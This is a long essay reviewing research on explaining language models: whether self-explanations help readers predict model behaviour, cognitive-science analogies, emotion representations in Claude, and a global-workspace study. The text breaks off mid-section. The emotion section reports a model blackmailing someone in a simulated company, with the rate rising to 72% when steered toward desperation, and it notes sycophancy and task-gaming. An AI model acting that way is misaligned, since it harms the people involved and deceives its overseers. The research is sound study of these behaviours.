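Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first tests with people that isolated the effect of the explanation. They collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 students about two small classifiers, one that judged film reviews and one that guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The classifier was right in half the test cases and wrong in the other half, so students could not do well just by giving the true answer. In half of the test, called forward simulation, students studied examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's output on new inputs. In the other half, called counterfactual simulation, they predicted its output on an altered version of an input whose explanation they had seen.

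Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped students predict the model. LIME's lists of influential input features raised their accuracy on the census data by 11 points from about 71%. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised their accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points from 63%. Students gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of several methods, but it brought no clear improvement. In general, their ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped on altered inputs. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed smaller benefits.

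Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to explanations that language models write about their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

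To measure this, Chen and colleagues had a language model write related questions. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Two scores use only the questions for which it implied one:

precision = share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer
generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

Judging explanations by precision alone would favour very narrow ones. "Muslims do not consume pork" is less general than "humans do not consume meat" because it settles fewer kinds of question, but it is more likely to be precise.

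The explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Chen and colleagues call this low, but they didn't measure how well people would have predicted the models' answers without the explanations. They also found that precision didn't correlate with plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent people found an explanation. This finding, like the students' ratings, suggests that training a model to write explanations people approve of won't necessarily make its behaviour easier to predict.

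### Explanations that models write about themselves

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline in a test of 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most questions list a few features of a person and ask for a yes-or-no judgement. The changed question in a pair describes another real person from the same dataset who differs in one or two features. Five other language models, none among the strongest available, acted as readers.

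The explanations raised readers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11% to 36.5%. The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

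Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model explains its own decisions better than another model can. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The drop was consistent, but about nine-tenths of the gain remained. The explanations therefore seem to have helped readers mostly by describing how a capable model would approach such a case, rather than how this one did.

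Researchers can also train a model to write explanations that better help a reader predict its behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They added hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and checked whether the model's answer changed when they removed the hint. They rewarded the model for reasoning that let a reader predict whether its answer would change.

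They scored the reader as follows:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A reader who always says the hint influenced the answer identifies every influenced answer but misjudges all the others, and so scores 0. Training raised the score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. For more general variations of the question, such as the same question about different things, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an option.

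The large gain is easier to achieve because the reader needs to know only whether the hint mattered, which the model can say in a sentence. A reader can't predict how a model will answer many different related questions from a single admission. Hase and Potts also deliberately made the general test hard by selecting questions on which the model and the reader disagreed about the right answer.

### Confidence without much accuracy

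These studies rarely use people as readers, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) had 28 human participants. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw an explanation that GPT-4 had written.

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanation always came in the second phase, so practice could account for some of either rise. An explanation that makes people much more confident but barely more accurate could still do harm if they rely on it.

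According to the participants' notes, explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the follow-up, but in other cases a persuasive detail drew people away from a correct first guess. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. The explanations raised the weaker model's score by about 30 points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. On one type of follow-up question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than a coin toss. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from explanations leading them to answer more often.

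### Behaviour that nobody expected

An explanation is most valuable when a model does something surprising. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study from August, looked for such behaviour in models' responses to real users. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain this piece of code:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

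With the inputs 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma usually said it was between 2 and 9. An automated investigator tried changes to the prompt, running the model 30 times on each. When it renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake fell from 26 responses in 30 to 1. The names had apparently led the model to treat "max" as the upper limit, regardless of how the code used it.

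Each experiment gives a claim for a reader to judge, in this case that renaming the inputs would change how often the mistake occurs. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed by at most 15. The false claims are plausible too, because the investigator thought they were worth testing.

The researchers asked two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to explain their own unexpected behaviour. These explanations didn't help any of five readers, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, predict the models' behaviour. The researchers then trained the Qwen models on the investigator's reports. The new explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones less accurate. These explanations confidently described specific experiments but were often wrong about the results, and strong readers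 already predicted well from the conversation alone.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of questions explains much of the difference between these results. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, the same few features matter in many cases, so if a model explains that chest pain decided one diagnosis, the reader can apply that rule to the next patient. In the August study, the cause was often an incidental detail, such as the name of an input, and the researchers had chosen the behaviour because it was unexpected. A model that describes the usual reasons for an answer will help readers predict ordinary cases but will be little help with these. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the conflict.

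The reader's strength also matters, since a strong reader has less to gain from an explanation. But this can't fully account for the results, because the untrained explanations in the August study didn't help weak readers either.

Findings also differ on whether models are better at predicting themselves than other models are. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples to judge claims about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same for Llama's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Both this finding and that of Mayne and colleagues could be right, because Karvonen and colleagues tested yes-or-no predictions after training, while Mayne and colleagues compared explanations from models without such training. But the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found was small.

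### Giving the reader something from inside the model

Most of these tests concern explanations that a model writes in words, not circuits or dictionaries. Some researchers have compared these written explanations with ones derived from experiments on the model or from its activations.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth tested feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that most affected the output. (A feature here is a piece of the prompt, not a direction in the activations.) They gave three open models a passage and a question about it, and found the influential parts by altering the passage and seeing how the answer changed. They stated the result in a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini read this explanation and tried to predict the model's exact answer to another question about the same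 passage.

| Explanation given to the reader | Gain in exact predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential word or word fragment | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

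Rewording the attributions made them more fluent but much less useful. The model's reasoning helped most, but much of the gain wasn't specific to that model. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by 18 on average. Some of the gain may have occurred because the reasoning revealed the answer. In one published example, the reasoning stated that the passage didn't mention the office in the new question, so the reader only had to infer that the model would give no answer. These results don't show that a model's reasoning describes its computation better than an attribution does.

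Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing interpretability methods. Before judging a claim, their readers could examine Gemma's activations at chosen points with one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, which gave labelled features; a natural language autoencoder, which gave a description in prose; or an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the readers' AUC-ROC scores, where 0.5 is what guessing would score.

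| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the readers, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Opus did use the tools' output. In one example, Gemma was asked for a small model to build a chatbot on and recommended one that can't generate text. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention this limitation, so Opus correctly predicted that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the request would make no difference.

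In another case, Gemma filled in a video channel name, "xqc", that the user hadn't given. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. Because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter.

The outputs usually mentioned both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The descriptions stated the connection for only three of the 479 claims where the change did affect the behaviour. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus more often judged that a change would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the change mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it did not.

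The same kinds of tools did help investigators in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a motivation trained into a model is easier to spot because it shows up as a concept absent from the prompt, whereas something in the prompt causes ordinary behaviour.

Even if the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, not for choosing between them, some of those hypotheses can be guessed without the tools. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained using natural language autoencoders. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess, but the result still weakens the claim that the tool was needed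 to think of them.

None of these studies gave the reader a circuit. ConSim (2025), by Antonin Poché and colleagues, is a related test for explanations in terms of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching because it might let readers come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The paper leaves open whether information about weights or circuits would help. Researchers could keep readers from running the experiment by describing a circuit before anyone chose the changed prompts, then comparing readers' predictions with and without that description.

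### Is prediction the right standard?

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Even if this is right, an explanation can help without being faithful. Suppose a loan model decides by postcode but explains its decisions by income. If poorer applicants mostly live in certain postcodes, an observer who relies on the false explanation will still predict most decisions correctly. Only applications where income and postcode point to different decisions, such as one from a rich applicant in a poor district, would expose it. Real data makes the test realistic but contains few such applications.

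A baseline can show that some false accounts add little to a reader's predictions, but it doesn't show that they are false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 in addition implies the right answer to every sum. A reader who knows that the model adds well already expects those answers, so the description would add almost nothing. A true description of the model's method would add little more unless it also showed which sums the model gets wrong.

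An explanation can also be true without letting its reader predict the model. Chen and colleagues note that this is the case for a model's weights. The thousands of rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic are easier to read than weights but almost as hard to use for prediction. A language model might be able to use an explanation that long, so a simulatability score always depends on who or what is reading the explanation.

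A true explanation may also leave out something the reader needs. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that it compared their weights. The reader must then predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader knows the method but not the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. If the model's answers vary from run to run, no explanation can make every prediction right. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this variation limits the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B to 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

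Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting these results has no practical use in itself, because anyone with access to the model can run the experiment. They treat the test as a stand-in for questions that such experiments can't settle, such as whether a model's unstated suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. If a tool fails on results that researchers can check, they have little reason to trust it on those questions. Success would be weaker evidence, because the causes revealed by editing a prompt may differ from the ones that matter there.

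Simulatability seems a good standard for an explanation meant to warn or guide its user, provided that the reader in the test resembles that user. It works poorly for choosing between accounts of a mechanism, because these tests change only the prompt. A reader given either of the two algorithms for exclusive-or would predict the model's outputs equally well, unless the test also included questions about swaps inside the network.

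## Analogies to human thought as explanations

People can often predict what a language model will do, without knowing anything about its internals, by asking what a sensible person would do in its place. This may be part of why Mayne and colleagues found that an explanation written by a different model helped readers nearly as much as the model's own. Researchers also use the likeness to human thought more deliberately. Some borrow methods that psychologists developed for studying minds, which requires assuming very little about the model. Others make the much stronger claim that the model believes, wants or fears something. Still others take from neuroscience only its rules about what an experiment on a complicated system can prove.

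### Methods from cognitive science

Psychologists have mostly had to study the mind by giving people tasks and examining their answers. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) suggest studying language models the same way, and they sort the available tools by Marr's three levels.

One of their examples starts from the computational level, the problem that the system solves. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so the model learns which pieces of text are common. McCoy and colleagues (2024) therefore expected it to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this should make no difference. When they asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often.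 It decoded a message in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time if the message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time if it was an unlikely string of words.

The method comes from the study of people, but the finding doesn't resemble human behavior, since anyone who can count 30 letters can count 29. The explanation helps predict which changes to a question will cause mistakes, without examining the model's internals. It predicts only the direction of the effect, because nothing about next-token prediction implies 17% rather than 70%. It also doesn't identify the procedure the model uses. A model that answered "30" for any list of about that length would do well on 30 and badly on 29 without counting at all.

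### Beliefs and goals as tools for prediction

Attributing beliefs and goals to a system can also be a way to predict what it will do, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move by tracing the electricity through its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or by working through its program, which he calls the design stance. Both would take far too long. It is quicker to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has the goal of winning and knows where the pieces are, and then working out its best move.

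Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the procedure.

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

A player who reasons this way expects the computer not to take a knight if doing so would lead to the loss of a rook.

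In 1971, Dennett said that the calculation is the same whether one speaks of a chess computer's beliefs or of its stored information, and he didn't claim that such computers really have beliefs. By 1981 he held that if attributing beliefs to a system reliably predicts its behaviour across a great many situations, the system is a believer in the full sense. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies the term "intentional system" to anything that people can predict and explain this way, "whatever its innards".

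On this view, we can justify saying that a language model wants to please the user without examining its internals, provided that this description correctly predicts often enough that the model will agree with the user's next opinion. But such predictive success reveals little about mechanism. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. The electrician had used this idea to work out how to protect Dennett's water pump, but nobody would look inside lightning for a mechanism that corresponds to wanting.

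The intentional stance also works worst for explaining a system's failures, which is where an explanation would be most useful. It assumes that the system is well designed for its goals, so it can't predict failures of design, as Dennett acknowledges. Someone who assumed that GPT-4 wanted to answer correctly and knew how to count would not have expected it to have trouble with the number 29.

### Reading beliefs from the inside

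In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should work out a model's beliefs and goals from its internal computation. He calls these propositional attitudes because each combines a proposition, such as "it is hot outside", with an attitude to it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

A list of active features doesn't show which proposition a model is representing or what attitude it takes towards that proposition. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when the proposition is known, the attitude may not be. The model could take "Members of this group don't get loans" to be true, or it could be trying to make it true, and these would lead to very different behaviour.

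Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system examines a model's computation and keeps a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log would distinguish cases that are hard to tell apart using the intentional stance. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test or because it has a goal of avoiding harm, and its behaviour might be the same in both cases on the requests that people have tried.

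To write such a log, researchers need to know what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another. Most philosophical theories appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or to use (what the state leads the system to do). Chalmers gives an example in which both kinds of theory give the same answer. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello and found that a probe could read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white tile. When they changed the activations from "black" to "white", the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

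A language model can hold and use information in a way that differs from what people would call a belief. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited GPT-J, an open language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with this belief would. But when a prompt began with Rome and asked for the name of a tower there, the model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could use the belief in either direction. The edit seems to have changed something narrower, closer to what the model says after the words "Eiffel Tower". Anyone who called it a belief would have wrongly predicted that the model would name the Eiffel Tower when asked about Rome.

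Chalmers argues that even if a language model can't have beliefs because it has no mind, as some people object, researchers can define broader attitudes that don't require one. In this broader sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70, which doesn't imply that it is conscious. Chalmers keeps one principle from human psychology, that a system with a goal tends to do what it represents as leading to that goal. Without this principle, attributing a goal to a system wouldn't help predict its behavior.

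The harder, practical problem is that probes need examples for which researchers already know the truth. These are easy to get for Othello but difficult to get for most of the world. Probes also mainly detect belief-like states, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend current methods to goals, which people concerned about safety most want to know about.

### Lessons from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have spent decades learning which conclusions an experiment on a brain supports, and they draw principles from this for research on neural networks. They do not borrow any claims about the contents of the mind.

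One use of analogies to human thought is to distinguish information that is present in a system from information that the system uses. When a person looks at a picture, researchers can read the object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

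Experiments on songbirds show that an intervention can also mislead by making a brain region look more essential than it is. If researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The brief silencing has such a large effect because the sudden loss disrupts other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one. Ablating part of a network is more like the brief silencing, because the remaining weights do not adjust. Researchers could imitate the permanent damage by training the network further after the ablation, but the training might build a new mechanism instead of revealing an old one.

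Hu and colleagues also advise treating the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. Neuroscientists once hoped that single cells responding to faces would explain how people recognise faces. Later work shifted attention to patterns across many cells. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of a task after excluding every cell that individually responded to those details. Interpretability researchers have similarly moved from neurons to features and circuits. Since components can change from one training run to another, Hu and colleagues suggest checking what stays constant, which may be the algorithm rather than the parts that carry it out.

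These lessons require only that a language model, like a brain, has many interacting parts. Researchers can use them to show that a conclusion goes too far, but not to determine what a model is doing.

### The argument from analogy

People who say that a model has a mental state or a human-like procedure often rely on an argument of this form.

1. People show a certain pattern of behaviour.
2. They show it because their minds have a certain structure.
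3. The model shows the same pattern.
4. So the model has the same structure.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise is only that the structure produces the pattern in people. Something else might produce it too. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the same answer to 36 + 59 as someone who carries the 1, and describes carrying it, but evidence from its internals suggests that it uses a different method.

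*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews a long-standing argument in cognitive science that the human mind manipulates symbols according to rules. The evidence is that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and that people constantly produce sentences they have never heard. Symbolic systems have these abilities built in, and early neural networks seemed to lack them. But language models now recombine ideas and produce new sentences too. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

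Language models show abilities that researchers had treated as evidence for symbols in human thought. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are weaker evidence for symbols in people than researchers had thought, not that the models contain symbols. They leave open how far networks have learned to imitate a symbolic system internally, but think the answer probably lies between full imitation and something entirely different. Behaviour alone can't show whether people or models use symbols internally.

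The argument is stronger if the analogy leads to a prediction that people would not otherwise have made. Psychologists have found that thinking aloud makes people worse at some tasks, such as recognising faces from a set with similar descriptions or learning categories that have exceptions. Language models usually do better when they write out their reasoning, but Ku and colleagues report that when Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks chosen from this research, written reasoning made them worse. The general trend alone would not have led people to expect this weakness. The result doesn't show that the cause is the same in people and models, but it would be worth testing whether both lose the same details when they put the material into words.

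Shared mistakes are also better evidence of a shared method than shared successes are, because fewer methods produce the same wrong answer than produce the right one. People who have to take in several objects at once sometimes combine their features wrongly, such as remembering a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. Campbell and colleagues (2024) found similar errors in models that describe images, and the errors were more common when the objects shared more features. This fits the idea that people and these models both process several objects in parallel using shared representations of colour and shape.

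Language models may share some human mistakes simply because they learned from text that people wrote. For example, people tend to judge an argument valid if they agree with its conclusion, and so do language models. This explanation is less likely for mixing up coloured shapes, which people rarely do in writing.

The best evidence would come from changing the supposed structure inside the model and checking whether behaviour changes as the analogy predicts.

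### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that they found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations tracked how pleasant or unpleasant a conversation was. They also helped predict misaligned behaviour, such as flattering the user, blackmail, and scoring well on a task without really doing it.

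*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that a model's representations of related emotions are similar, and that the main axes along which the representations differ roughly match valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or excited). Psychologists have found a similar arrangement when people compare emotions. The model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The directions that represent the present speaker's emotion overlap with directions that the researchers extracted from third-person stories.

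Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model with these directions, which changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved. In one scenario, set in a simulated company, the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone and did so in 22% of runs. When the researchers strengthened the direction for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm", the rate rose to 72%. Steering the other way reduced it to 0%.

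The researchers concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning internal states that affect its behaviour much as emotions affect a person's. They didn't claim that Claude feels anything, and they didn't address whether it is conscious.

The analogy predicts this result, since desperate people do things they would otherwise avoid. But at least one other explanation predicts it too. A model trained on many stories has learned that desperate characters take drastic steps, so strengthening its representation of desperation may lead it to write what such a character would do. The overlap with third-person stories fits this explanation well. If the model uses the same representation for characters and for its own conduct, it may be hard to distinguish these explanations by any experiment.

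The drop to 0% doesn't prove that desperation caused the original 22% either. Pushing the model towards calm might prevent blackmail whatever its cause, just as a sedative might stop someone who was blackmailing out of greed.

Goldenberg and Gross object on different grounds, arguing that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation and reorganising how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude's representations do part of the interpreting, but they see no sign of the reorganisation and think the study found representations of what emotion words mean. They would not require a body or conscious feeling for an emotion, and they count a crowd's fear as a real emotion even though no single brain contains it.

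One of their arguments seems weak by this standard. They note that human emotions don't have uniform signatures in the brain, and conclude that Claude's consistent representations are unlike ours. If the material doesn't matter, a consistent direction could do the same job as a variable pattern of brain activity. Their point about reorganisation is better, but they support it partly by noting that every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. The weights of the attention heads are fixed, but where the heads attend depends on the activations, so steering towards fear could narrow the model's attention to threatening words. Researchers could measure this and test whether the effect persists over a long conversation.

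In *how emotions affect llms*, researchers at Stanford's Luo Lab call it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in a language model. They still think their experiments support something like psychiatric monitoring and treatment for models, which would require only the link between a model's representations and its behaviour.

### A bag of popcorn

A well-known task tests whether children understand that someone else can believe something false. In one version, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands beliefs will say that the person expects chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes work by Kosinski (2024) in which GPT-4 solved about as many newly written tasks of this type as six-year-olds do. Because the tasks were new, the model couldn't have memorised them word for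 word.

Children who pass a false-belief test about a mislabelled bag of popcorn rarely fail an easier version in which the bag is transparent and the person can see the popcorn. Anyone who judged a model as they would a child would expect the same of the model. Ullman (2023) tried changes like this on GPT-3.5. In many cases it passed the original test but failed the altered one, still attributing the false belief to a person who could see what was in the bag. Passing the original test was therefore weaker evidence of how GPT-3.5 would handle the easier version than it is for a child.

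Ullman thought that models probably had no ability to track beliefs. Pi and colleagues (2025) examined the errors more closely and found that many came instead from a failure to infer that a person can see through a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this in the prompt, many of the errors disappeared. This inference might well be harder for a system that has learned about the world only from text than for a child.

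The reply shows that the failures aren't good evidence that models can't represent beliefs, but it isn't good evidence that they can either, because a prompt that says the person can see the popcorn nearly gives away the answer. An interchange intervention would be more informative. If researchers found an activation that seemed to represent the person's belief, they could replace it with one from a story in which the person believes something else, and check whether the model changed its prediction of what the person will do while still correctly reporting what is in the bag.

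### Projection and dismissal

The popcorn test misled some people into taking a pass as a sign of a human ability, and others into taking a failure as a sign that the ability was missing.

Researchers can easily project human concepts onto a model because they label its features in human language. Anthropic's feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature labelled "sycophancy", which was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the feature might mark a habit rather than a concept the model is using. Researchers who look only for states with human names will also miss states that human language has no name for.

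To answer the charge of projection, Dennett imagined predicting the behaviour of creatures on another planet by assuming that they perceive their surroundings and act rationally to survive. This "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" attributes rationality, perception and action to the creatures, but no particular human hopes or weaknesses. Someone who calls a model desperate assumes much more, including how long the state will last and what will relieve it, and each of these assumptions needs its own test.

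People make the opposite mistake when they deny that a model has a capacity because it learned or exercises that capacity in an unfamiliar way. Keller and Eisenmann criticise the argument that, because training only rewards predicting the next word, language models merely memorise patterns. A simple training goal doesn't imply a simple method. Nanda and colleagues trained their clock network only to give correct sums, and it learned to do so using trigonometry.

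Griffiths and colleagues recommend "species-fair" comparisons, which put people and models on a roughly equal footing. People get lost in sentences such as "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and psychologists attribute this to limited memory, not a lack of grammar. Some of a network's failures on long inputs may likewise not show that it lacks the underlying ability. But a determined defender of a model could excuse any failure this way. Pi and colleagues avoided this by identifying a specific obstacle, missing knowledge about transparent bags, and showing that many of the errors went away when they supplied that knowledge.

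## A tested analogy: the global workspace

Broad comparisons between models and people are hard to test unless they come from a theory with definite predictions. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain human consciousness, makes several such predictions.

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, and people are unaware of nearly everything these processors do to recognise a face or keep the body upright. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, from which all the processors can read it. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The workspace can hold little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter, and people absorbed in one task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre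 Changeux developed a version in which information enters either suddenly and completely or not at all. They call this sudden entry ignition. Loops between brain regions then keep the information active.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the theory to design experiments on language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they looked for representations that the model could put into words, then tested whether the same representations did the other jobs of a workspace. The experiments don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences, as Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* also points out.

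### The Jacobian lens

To find these representations, Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output number changes with each input number. They compute one for each layer ℓ as follows.

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the residual stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to h would alter the final layer's vector at the same position and at every later position t′.
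3. Average the results over all the positions in a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text.

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ translates it into the form that the model uses at its last layer. The model's normal final step then turns the result into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm rescales the vector, the matrix W_U converts it to scores, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. The same calculation gives each token a direction at each layer, which is the token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ.

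The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from an effect that depends on one prompt. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in every context, while a push along another raises it by 4 in one context out of a hundred and has no effect in the rest. The averages are 0.4 and 0.04, so the lens gives more weight to the direction that works everywhere.

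An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies the model's final step directly to the activation, which works well only in late layers. Another, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from the activation. If the model has to identify France before it can answer "Paris", the tuned lens tends to show "Paris" instead of "France", because "Paris" predicts the output best. The Jacobian lens is better at showing the intermediate step, "France".

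A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so combining enough token directions can produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations made by adding positive amounts of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. An activation made of three parts "spider" and two parts "legs" belongs to the J-space, while one that takes 500 tokens to build does not. Every activation can be split into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

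The lens gives sensible words only in the middle of the model, from about 38% to 92% of the way through its layers. Before that its output is mostly noise, and after that it shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle layers the workspace. They can't tell whether the early layers contain nothing the model could report or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

### Report and deliberate control

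In a simple test of report, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" token directions in the activation, leaving everything perpendicular to those two directions unchanged. For example, 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" would become 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby". After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

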